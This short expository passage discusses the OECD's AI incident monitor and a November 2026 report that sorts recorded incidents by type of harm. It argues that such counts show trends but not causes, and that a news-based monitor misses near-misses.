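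The OECD's terms do not depend on a diagnosis, so people can start counting before any investigation is complete. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026, sorts the OECD's records through August by the kind of harm, such as harm to rights, physical safety or economic assets. Counts like these can show which harms are becoming more common but not what to fix, because a deliberate fraud and a flawed reward get the same label if both cost people money. The OECD's monitor also relies on news reports, so it would probably never record an engineer who missed a week on the ward where nobody fell ill.
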